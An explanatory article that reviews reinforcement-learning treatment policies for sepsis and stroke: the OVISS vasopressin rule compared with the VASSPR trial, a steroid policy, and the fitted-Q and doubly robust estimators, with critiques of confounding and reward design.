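In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues cited the Festor study and the Jeter critique as evidence that sepsis systems can give unsafe recommendations in unusual situations. They still considered it unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice. They tested a different model, which finds the 100 most similar moments in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

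Using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients, they estimated that its recommendations were worth 2.97 points more than the doctors' decisions, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61. They then divided the patients by complexity. The estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below for patients with abnormal values in many organ systems. The intervals for both estimates include zero, so the model may not be worse than doctors in such cases. But the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant in both groups, and these are the patients whose doctors were most likely to want help.

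In the second part of the study, 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six complex written cases taken from real patients. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every option without seeing the model's output. The table shows how often the physicians chose a top-rated option, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice shown | Physicians' actual choices | Always following the advice |
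|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made much better decisions than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan. An estimate of the model's own value would not have shown this.

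The experiment tests decisions prospectively, but doesn't carry them out on patients. It uses expert ratings instead of measuring survival, and the six cases were deliberately difficult, so the results may not apply to ordinary patients. It also can't show how physicians would respond during a busy shift, when a poor recommendation could harm a real patient.

### A steroid policy from 2026

Sivaraman and colleagues went well beyond the 2018 evaluation, but other recent work stays closer to it. For example, in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) still use four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, although they learn the reward from discharge summaries.

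In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CQL, which builds pessimism into training, to learn daily doses of glucocorticoids (steroid drugs that reduce inflammation) from data on 3,070 patients. They tested the policy on data from 372 patients in a separate database. They also compared patients by severity and found a similar estimated advantage in each group.

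They evaluated the policy with fitted Q-evaluation instead of importance sampling. This method does not need patients' whole treatment histories to match the policy, but it depends on a fitted Q-function where data are scarce. The estimated value was 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparison did not include a random or no-treatment policy. A no-treatment policy would be especially useful because the learned policy withheld steroids more often than the doctors did. However, Zhang and colleagues had excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so the data contain few if any examples of patients who never received steroids.

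A simpler check is to calculate the doctors' own value directly from the recorded outcomes. The final reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average final reward was about 0.23. No policy could score above 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward with small daily bonuses, worth at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Even with the largest bonus every day, the doctors' average would be at most about 1.28. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, an estimate of 1.84 for the doctors' policy is impossible, and the learned policy's 0.10 advantage is much smaller than that discrepancy.

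## A learned rule beside a randomised trial: vasopressin in septic shock

Researchers have used old patient records to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. A large randomised trial has addressed a closely related question. The records suggested that the learned rule, which mostly started the drug earlier, would save lives. The trial found no benefit from starting earlier. It did not test the learned rule, so both results can be correct, but it makes some explanations of the rule's apparent benefit more likely than others.

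### When to add a second drug

In septic shock, blood vessels widen so much that blood pressure becomes dangerously low. Doctors usually begin with norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows blood vessels), and raise the dose until the pressure is adequate. High doses can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage heart muscle and weaken the immune response. Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism, and patients in septic shock tend to have too little of it. Adding it lets doctors use less norepinephrine.

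International guidelines from 2021 suggest adding vasopressin when the response to norepinephrine is inadequate, but they set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to add it. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reading medical AI studies, cites the guidelines' remark that some doctors start vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Some hospitals also restrict vasopressin because of its cost.

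Earlier trials mostly tested whether vasopressin works, not when to start it. One of them, VASST, gave 778 patients either vasopressin or more norepinephrine, according to NEJM Clinician. Vasopressin seemed to benefit only patients with less severe shock, who were receiving less than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute (about 0.19 µg/kg/min for someone weighing 80 kg). The difference between the severity groups could have been due to chance (P = 0.10). Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that shows a 5% lower risk of death, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher.

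### The OVISS rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used RL to learn when to start vasopressin in adults already receiving norepinephrine for septic shock. The study, called OVISS, covers 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The researchers developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals. They also tested it on 10,217 patients from elsewhere: 3,056 from one Boston hospital, 910 from 208 hospitals across the country and 6,251 from a Pennsylvania hospital group.

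Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin or wait. It doesn't set the dose or decide when to stop the drug. The state contains fixed facts such as age and weight, and 14 hourly variables, including blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate. It also includes the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive care research, lists the rewards:

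| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the soft time limit is 100 hours. The algorithm was fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that refits the whole Q-function on each pass through the data. The Bottom Line objects that it had no pessimism, meaning no penalty for choosing actions that the records didn't contain. Yet the records contained few examples of starting vasopressin. Doctors had started it in only 908 of the 3,608 California patients, and each patient contributes at most one hour of starting, compared with up to 120 hours of waiting.

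The table compares the doctors' decisions with the rule's recommendations for the 10,217 patients from other hospitals. All rows except the first give medians at the time of starting vasopressin.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
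| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The one-hour difference understates the change because the doctors' median covers only patients who received vasopressin. The rule also recommended the drug for at least 6,500 patients who never received it, and the records can't show directly what it would have done for them.

Local habits may explain part of the difference in dose. Doctors at the California hospitals started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.6 in Pennsylvania. The rule's median of 0.20 is therefore early compared with practice in Pennsylvania, but not compared with that of the California doctors whose records trained it. The hospitals' records also differ on mechanical ventilation, one of the rule's inputs, which is recorded for 9% of the Boston patients and 75% of the Pennsylvania patients. Part of that gap may come from how the databases record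 ventilation.

### A higher estimated reward

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's results, to compare the average reward under the rule with the average under the doctors' decisions. The rule's average was 31 points higher, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. On the 628 California test patients alone, it was 15 points higher, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, which is too wide to show whether the rule or the doctors did better.

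The 31-point difference does not measure lives saved. About 41% of the patients from other hospitals died, so the penalty for death lowered the average reward by about 8 points per patient. Even a rule that prevented every death could gain only those 8 points from the penalty. On The Bottom Line's scale, the rest of the 31 would have to come from hours survived and short-term improvements. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a difference for each part of the reward, including 29 for mortality and 35 for norepinephrine dose. The five differences add up to 149, so they can't be simple shares of the total.

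Giving vasopressin can add some of these points without improving survival, because it raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. Murray and colleagues warn that such small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. Three hours in which every measure improved would add 21 points, one more than a death subtracts. In an example from The Bottom Line that counts only the points for survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44.

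The estimate also depends on the few patients whose treatment matched the rule throughout. Only 338 patients started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended. Based on the published counts, at most another 509 never received the drug and never had it recommended by the rule. So treatment matched the rule for at most 847 of the 10,217 patients, or 8%. If the evaluation treated the rule as a fixed choice in each state, the effective sample size was at most 847.

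### Fewer deaths when doctors agreed with the rule

For their other main result, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the doctor's action in each hour agreed with the rule, then compared the odds of death in hospital after agreement and disagreement. The adjusted odds were 19% lower with agreement (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). That reduction in the odds would lower a mortality of 40% to about 35%.

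Unlike the AI Clinician's U-shaped curve, this comparison adjusts for how ill the patients were. It weights each treatment decision by how unlikely it was given the patient's recorded condition, so a patient who had a 20% chance of the treatment they received counts about five times. When this works, patients whose doctors agreed with the rule have similar recorded characteristics to those whose doctors disagreed, but unrecorded characteristics can still differ. The researchers also capped the largest weights, which makes the result less erratic but can add bias. The Bottom Line asks how many weights they had to cap.

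The lower mortality depended on training choices. With a discount factor of 0.95, which shortens the soft time limit from 100 hours to 20, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. A hospital would have no clear reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps, so this sensitivity suggests that the result is not stable across hyperparameters.

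Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the learned rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Treatment that matched any of the simple rules was associated with higher odds of death. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin unrealistically late, and suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min instead. An early fixed threshold would have been a more useful comparison, because it could have shown whether choosing a time for each patient has any benefit beyond starting early.

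### The VASSPR trial

VASSPR compared adding vasopressin early, when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, with waiting until that total reached 0.4 (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Both strategies were within normal practice and used the same dose of vasopressin.

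The trial took place at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. A computer randomly chose each hospital's strategy for the first month, and the hospital then switched strategies every month. Patients belonged to the group for the strategy in force when they entered the trial, whatever treatment they later received. In this design, called a cluster-randomised crossover, each hospital serves as its own comparison, and the sickest patients are not particularly likely to arrive in early-start months.

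The hospitals built the strategy into their electronic ordering system. A doctor could order vasopressin along with the first vasopressor, and a nurse would start it when the dose reached the threshold. If the doctor had left out the vasopressin order, a pop-up offered it. Doctors knew which strategy was in use and could depart from it for any patient. The primary outcome was death from any cause within 28 days, which is hard to misjudge even when the treatment is known.

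The trial's results, from 3,959 adults, appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no significant difference in survival or other measures of recovery, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier use did not improve mortality or other outcomes. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient's shock gets worse before adding vasopressin.

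The trial enrolled almost twice the 2,050 patients forecast. Enrolment was to end when the hospitals moved to a new records system, rather than at a set number of patients, and it closed in July 2025. The forecast assumed 16 months at the first hospital and 12 at the others, or 160 hospital-months. The final schedule had 186, which is 16% more. Most of the extra patients therefore came from faster enrolment, with each hospital enrolling about 21 patients a month instead of the expected 13.

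With 2,050 patients, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-percentage-point fall in mortality, from 33.0% to 27.6%. By the same calculation, a trial with 3,959 patients would have the same chance of detecting a fall of about four points. A statistically non-significant result can still be compatible with a smaller benefit, and the confidence interval shows how large that benefit could be.

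### What the trial says about the rule

VASSPR began 13 months before the OVISS paper appeared, and its protocol paper doesn't cite OVISS. The trial tested two fixed thresholds, while the learned rule uses many measurements to choose the hour to start vasopressin for each patient.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Chosen for each patient | One threshold for everyone |
| Comparison | Agreement or disagreement with the rule | Early or late strategy |
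| How patients became comparable | Adjustment for recorded differences | Random assignment |
| Deaths | Adjusted odds 19% lower with agreement | No significant difference |

A good individual rule could help even if neither fixed threshold is better than the other, so VASSPR doesn't rule out a benefit from individual timing. Suppose an early start lowers the risk of death by four percentage points in half of patients and raises it by four points in the rest. Starting everyone early would then give the same average mortality as starting everyone late. A rule that started vasopressin early only in the patients who benefit would lower mortality by two points compared with either strategy.

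The trial is much stronger evidence against the simpler idea that earlier vasopressin generally saves lives. Some readers took that idea from OVISS. CHEST Physician, for example, used the title *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. The trial's thresholds also roughly span the norepinephrine doses at which the rule usually starts vasopressin. The middle half of the rule's starts came at doses between 0.08 and 0.45 µg/kg/min, so a general benefit from starting near the bottom of that range should have appeared in the trial.

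Even before the trial reported, one of OVISS's own checks had also shown no clear support in the records for giving everyone vasopressin early. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested a rule of starting it in every patient two hours after the onset of shock, as a control that they expected to have no effect on mortality. The odds ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30.

### Four ways to explain the difference

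**The treatments differed by less than the thresholds suggest.** VASSPR's planners expected about 30% of its patients never to reach a dose of 0.1, so the choice of strategy should make no difference to them. Patients whose dose peaked between 0.1 and 0.4 would receive vasopressin only under the early strategy. Those whose dose rose above 0.4 would receive it under either strategy, but at different times. If the dose climbed from 0.1 to 0.4 within an hour, the difference in timing would be small. For overall mortality to differ by four points, the early strategy would have to lower it by between five and six points among the patients it could affect.

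Doctors could ignore the strategy, which would weaken the contrast further. Suppose 60% of patients received vasopressin under the early strategy and 40% under the late one. If the drug lowered the risk of death by five percentage points in the extra 20%, total mortality would fall by only one point, which a trial of this size would probably miss. The protocol requires the researchers to track how many patients received vasopressin and how high their doses of other vasopressors rose, to measure how far the strategies changed care. If adherence were weak and the trial found no survival benefit, the drug itself could still help, but the result would not support the claim that recommending earlier use, with this trial's alerts and order forms, improves survival.

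**Vasopressin may benefit only some patients.** VASST's results for less severe shock are consistent with this, and a benefit of five points in a fifth of patients would also change the total by just one point. The VASSPR protocol plans separate comparisons by factors such as age, source of infection, heart disease and organ failure outside the circulation. These only partly cover the features that mattered most to the learned rule, which were time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. However, a benefit limited to few patients would be a weak defence of the OVISS rule, because it gives vasopressin to 87% of patients and mostly decides when to treat rather than whom.

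**Unrecorded differences may have produced the result in OVISS.** Doctors often save a second vasopressor for the sickest patients, which would make vasopressin look harmful, but confounding can also make it look helpful. A doctor who adds vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics promptly and watch the patient more closely, and Kalimouttou and colleagues mention such vigilance as a possible reason for the better outcomes. Decisions to limit care could have a similar effect. If a family has decided against more intensive treatment, the doctor may withhold vasopressin even when the rule recommends it, and the patient is likely to die, which makes departing from the rule look harmful. The rule's inputs don't include the timing of antibiotics or decisions to limit care.

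The study's E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to explain the result, is only moderate at 1.46. Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked whether agreement with the rule was related to dying in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and found no clear link. This is a weak test for confounding by severity of illness, the kind that matters most, because very ill patients are more likely to die in any hour, odd or even. The check could find no link even if the sickest patients were concentrated in one group.

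Patients whose treatment follows a rule can have better survival for reasons other than the rule. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) examined the records of 155 patients at a Spanish hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose treatment followed the protocol and 52.6% among the others. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with about twice the odds of death. The protocol may be good, and its threshold is close to the learned rule's median of 0.20, but such a large difference in mortality more plausibly reflects differences between patients or in the rest of their care than the timing of one drug. De Nadal warns of both confounding and errors related to the timing of treatment.

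**The rule may have learned to improve the wrong measures.** Vasopressin can raise blood pressure and reduce the need for norepinephrine without changing survival. This would explain why the rule had a high estimated reward but the trial found no fall in deaths. It can't by itself explain the odds ratio of 0.81, which is based on deaths. Confounding is the most likely of the four explanations for that result, although a real benefit from individual timing remains possible.

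The kidney results add to the doubt. In OVISS, agreement with the rule was associated with 53% lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (interval 51% to 54%). VASSPR's key secondary outcome was the number of days alive without that therapy. An effect as large as the one in OVISS should be easier to detect than a small change in mortality, yet the reported trial results show no such improvement. The difference between the treatments tested may contribute to this discrepancy, but the narrow interval in OVISS does not rule out bias.

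### A trial of the learned rule

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the rule at the bedside. A trial would have to test the rule as a piece of software in a working hospital, where laboratory results arrive late and doctors may disagree with the advice. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the rule.** The researchers publish the exact version, including how it handles missing measurements, and don't retrain it during the trial.
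2. **Run it silently.** The software receives live patient data but shows doctors nothing. The researchers check how often it recommends vasopressin, whether its inputs arrive in time and whether specialists consider any recommendation dangerous.
3. **Compare three strategies.** One group receives usual care, another receives the rule's advice, and another follows a fixed threshold that starts vasopressin in about as many patients, and about as early, as the rule does.
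4. **Measure what happens to patients.** The main outcome is death within 28 days, with separate checks for poor blood flow to the fingers or gut, heart rhythm problems and cardiogenic shock. The training reward has no part in the main comparison.
5. **Record what doctors do.** For each recommendation, the researchers note whether the doctor followed it and how long treatment took to start.

The comparison with a fixed threshold is essential because if the rule did better than usual care but no better than the threshold, hospitals could use the threshold instead of the software. Individual timing would be justified if the rule did better than the threshold, as it would in the example where an early start helps half of patients and harms the rest.

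Such a trial would have to be large. With two groups, it would need about 7,500 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 33% to 30%, and about 17,000 to detect a fall to 31%. Randomising whole hospitals instead of individual patients would require more, and adding a third group would increase these numbers by half. VASSPR shows that a hospital system can enrol thousands of patients during ordinary care, and Europa Press reports that Intermountain Health, which ran it, is already using the same infrastructure for more trials.

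A smaller study could first test whether the advice changes treatment. The Cleveland Clinic has registered a pilot of this kind, described in Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*. It plans to randomise about 300 patients through alerts in the electronic record, and its main aim is to show that the two groups start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The pilot uses dose thresholds instead of the OVISS rule, but the same design would work for the rule. If doctors who see the rule's advice start vasopressin no earlier than those who don't, a trial with thousands of patients could not show whether the advice is any good.

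## When the reward misleads: stroke treatment in a Korean registry

The vasopressin rule may have learned to improve short-term measures that have little effect on survival. Even a reward based on how patients fare months later can mislead, because that outcome depends heavily on how ill they were before treatment. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose drugs after a stroke, and they appeared to improve on physicians' decisions. Most of that improvement disappeared when Rhee removed patients' expected outcomes from the reward. The estimates came mainly from fitted Q-evaluation, so the result depends on what that method can measure.

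### Fitted Q-evaluation step by step

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to estimate the value of one fixed policy $\pi$ from old records. It works as follows:

1. Set the estimate $Q_0$ to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the current estimate of what follows under the policy: $y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q_k(s',a')$. At the last step of a record, $y = r$.
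3. Fit a new function to these targets by regression: $Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum \left(f(s,a) - y\right)^2$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Average the result over the patients' starting states: $\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_a \pi(a|s_{i,0})\,\hat Q(s_{i,0},a)$.

Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, while FQE averages over the actions the policy would take, so it doesn't inflate values by repeatedly picking the largest estimate. The stroke study has only two decisions, so two rounds of fitting are enough. The first predicts patients' outcomes from their condition and treatment at discharge, and the second uses those predictions to estimate the value of the earlier treatment.

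FQE needs records of the actions the policy would take and a family of functions that can represent the policy's values. It also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. On the heparin ward, if FQE used the same ten patients whose lucky outcomes made dose B look good, it would estimate the value of always giving B as 8 instead of the true 5. Using records from other patients would remove that bias, but with only ten more patients on dose B, the estimate would still be rough.

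### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted model and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\left[r - \hat R(s,a)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ is the average prediction for the actions the policy would take. The estimate for a policy is the mean of this quantity over all patients.

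In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new heparin patients, ten received dose B, and five of those ten were in range. The policy always gives B, and the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.80 for it. The ten patients each have a weight of 100, and the rest have a weight of 0. The average correction is 10 × 100 × (0.50 − 0.80) / 1,000, or −0.30, which lowers the estimate from 0.80 to the correct 0.50.

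If the analyst wrongly believed that clinicians gave B 2% of the time, the weights would be 50 and the estimate would be 0.65. With a correct model, the prediction errors would average zero, so the wrong weights would not bias the estimate. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate can be accurate if either the model or the weights are correct. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) describes this property for a related estimator. The correction is still noisy because it depends on ten patients, and its standard error is about 0.16.

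*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the method to sequences, working backwards from the last decision:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma \hat V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The weights now multiply from one decision to the next, so a few patients can again dominate the estimate.

### When the two estimators disagree

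*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to sepsis policies. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and a separate value model picks one. The table shows the estimated differences between the policies' value and the doctors' value for 500 test patients from the Boston database.

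| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with value-based selection | +0.214 | +0.118 |
| Language model that only imitates doctors | −0.775 | +0.016 |
| Neural network in the style of the AI Clinician | −1.183 | +0.079 |
| Random treatment | −2.165 | −0.172 |

The estimators disagree on whether the imitator and the neural network are better or worse than the doctors. The doubly robust result for the imitator is hard to believe, since a policy trained to copy doctors should do about as well as they do. The doubly robust value for random treatment was −1.498, but no policy can have a value below −1, because the rewards were +1 for survival and −1 for death.

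FQE also underestimated the doctors' results. Of the test patients, 15.2% died, which gives the doctors an average final reward of 0.70, or roughly 0.64 after discounting, but FQE estimated 0.567. The difference is more than half of the gain it estimated for the full system, though some of the error may cancel when comparing two policies.

Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the estimators more informative than either result alone, but acknowledge that the doubly robust estimator uses the FQE predictions, so the two are not independent. The effective sample size for their full system was 1.9 patients out of 500. At a second hospital, the system's estimated advantage was +0.058, with an interval that included zero.

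### The stroke study

After a stroke caused by a blocked artery, doctors prescribe drugs to prevent another clot. Antiplatelet drugs stop blood cells from sticking together, and anticoagulants slow the clotting process. Many patients also receive a statin, which lowers cholesterol. Guidelines leave some of these choices open, such as when to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke.

Rhee used a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 specialised hospitals in South Korea. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. Each patient's record has two treatment decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. Physicians chose from six treatments and used them very unevenly. For example, 58.9% of patients left hospital on two antiplatelet drugs, but only 2.5% on an anticoagulant alone. The main outcome is disability after three months on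 the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

The study covers five algorithm families (CQL, BCQ, IQL, Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning) and 14 rewards, but not every combination. With a shared reward, no family showed a gain over physicians. CQL's estimates ranged from −0.0088 to +0.0025 across five levels of pessimism, and IQL scored below the physicians. Rhee then used one CQL setting to compare the main reward designs.

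Importance sampling was of little use here because the learned policy recommended an anticoagulant alone far more often than physicians did, which left an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21%. The direct Q-values, which the algorithms assigned to their own policies, were also of little use, since they were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates across about 450 training runs. FQE is itself an estimate, and even a modest difference makes a large ratio when its value is close to zero, but a discrepancy this large is a good reason not to report direct Q-values alone.

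The records also contained little information that sequential learning could use. Of the 421 features in the state, 414 were practically the same at both decisions. Six of the remaining features described treatments. The seventh was a stroke severity score after 24 hours, which was missing for about 80% of patients.

### A gain that changed with the reward

The standard reward is the negative of the disability score divided by six, with an extra penalty of 0.3 for death and a bonus of 0.1 for little or no disability. It also includes a small reward for early improvement when a 24-hour score is available. A second version subtracts 0.2 if the patient gets markedly worse within 72 hours.

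Rhee suspected that these rewards mostly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. If so, a difference in severity could look like a benefit of treatment, as with the AI Clinician's U-shaped curve. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. To test for it, Rhee used a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts about their condition before treatment, and based the new reward only on the difference between actual and predicted disability. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes.

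| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Disability minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability minus prediction, with deterioration penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and deterioration, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

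The p-value was 0.0002 for the gain of +0.0101 and 0.291 for the gain of +0.0025. All the gains are small. One point of disability is worth 0.167, so +0.0101 is equivalent to a one-point improvement in about one patient in 16.

The first four rows of the table form a factorial experiment, which changes two things separately and together to see whether the effect of one depends on the other. Subtracting predicted disability lowers the gain by 0.0036 without the deterioration penalty and by 0.0167 with it. The average of these two effects, −0.0101, and the difference between them, −0.0130, match the figures Rhee reports (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004).

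Rhee also states that confounding in the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall in the gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025. Subtracting predicted disability lowered the gain by 0.0167, and subtracting predicted deterioration then raised it by 0.0090, for a net fall of 0.0076. The percentage is the first change divided by the net fall, and it can exceed 100 because the two changes went in opposite directions. It does not measure the share of the gain due to confounding.

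A similar comparison used disability after one year in 35,744 of the patients. The gain was +0.0133 with recorded disability (p = 0.001) and −0.0004 after subtracting predictions, a change of −0.0137. Rhee reports an average change of −0.0069 over the two outcome dates, so the change at three months in this comparison must have been close to zero. The one-year comparison tests a different outcome date but is not an independent replication, because it uses mostly the same patients in the same hospitals.

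### What subtracting a prediction can change

Let $b(x_0)$ be a prediction based only on facts that precede treatment. If we subtract it from the final reward, the value of any policy in this two-decision problem becomes

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b(x_0)].$$

No policy can change the patients' condition on arrival, so the last term is the same for every policy, and the true difference between two fixed policies does not change. Suppose physicians' patients have average disability scores of 1 if mildly ill and 4 if severely ill, and a policy would lower the average for severely ill patients to 3.8. With equal numbers of each, the policy lowers the overall average from 2.5 to 2.4. After subtracting predictions of 1 and 4, the physicians' average is 0 and the policy's is −0.1, so the improvement is still 0.1.

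A fall in the estimated gain must then have another cause. Part of it may reflect a real change in the goal, because the version with predicted disability also drops the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. Adding the deterioration penalty changes the goal too.

Another possible cause is that the policies changed. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the effective sample size rose from 0.21% with the standard reward to 2.5% with the reward that subtracted predictions. The importance weights depend on the policy's choices, not on the reward, so the two policies must have recommended different treatments for some patients.

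The last two rows of the table show roughly how much the estimates can change for such reasons. Their rewards differ only by a prediction of early deterioration, again based on facts that precede treatment, so any fixed policy has the same true gain over physicians under both. The estimated gains, however, are −0.0065 and +0.0025. Estimation error and retraining alone therefore changed the result by 0.0090, more than the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025.

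Another of Rhee's checks compares two fixed policies, giving every patient a statin and giving it to none, using a separate outcome model for each group. The estimated benefit fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088 after Rhee subtracted predicted disability. The true difference can't have changed, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong. Physicians prescribed statins least often to women aged 75 and over, who had the most severe strokes on average, so a model that adjusts incompletely for severity would overstate the benefit of statins. Subtracting the prediction first leaves less severity to adjust for. Rhee calculated that the subtraction might also hide up to 27% of a real benefit, but that is too little to explain the 75% fall.

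This supports the warning that severity can create an apparent benefit, but it attributes that benefit to the estimator. A direct test would evaluate the same trained policy with and without the predictions. Any difference in the estimated gain would then be estimation error.

### A small benefit remains possible

The final estimate does not rule out a benefit, because its interval runs up to +0.0075, above the original gain of +0.0069. Even a gain of +0.0025, if real, would equal a one-point improvement in about one patient in 67. Rhee accepts that effects too small for this study to detect could matter across a whole population.

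The estimates also vary by more than their intervals suggest. For the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the estimated gain. With predicted disability subtracted from the reward, the difference was 0.007, which is within Rhee's limit of 0.02 but still twice the estimated gain for that reward.

The analysis left out about 4,900 patients because they had no three-month score. Their strokes were more severe on average than those of the patients who remained. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) explains that FQE can be biased when the chance of recording a reward depends on the reward itself. The paper's correction uses the patient's next recorded state to recover information about the missing reward, but a stroke patient who misses the three-month check may have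 no later record.

The study has one author, who works for the medical AI company JLK Inc., and it uses data from one registry. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) received an anticoagulant, so a policy might have more room to improve care elsewhere. Three-month disability is also an indirect measure of the benefit of drugs that mainly prevent further strokes. When Rhee looked directly at repeat strokes caused by blocked arteries, none of three treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction.

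### An E-value built on a standard error

The E-value, which the vasopressin study also reported, is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

If one group of patients dies twice as often as another, the E-value is 3.41.

Rhee converted the stroke policies' gains in average reward into "risk ratios" with the formula $RR = e^{|\text{gain}|/\text{standard error}}$. The gain of +0.0101 was about 2.24 standard errors, which gives a "risk ratio" of 9.4 and an E-value of 18.37.

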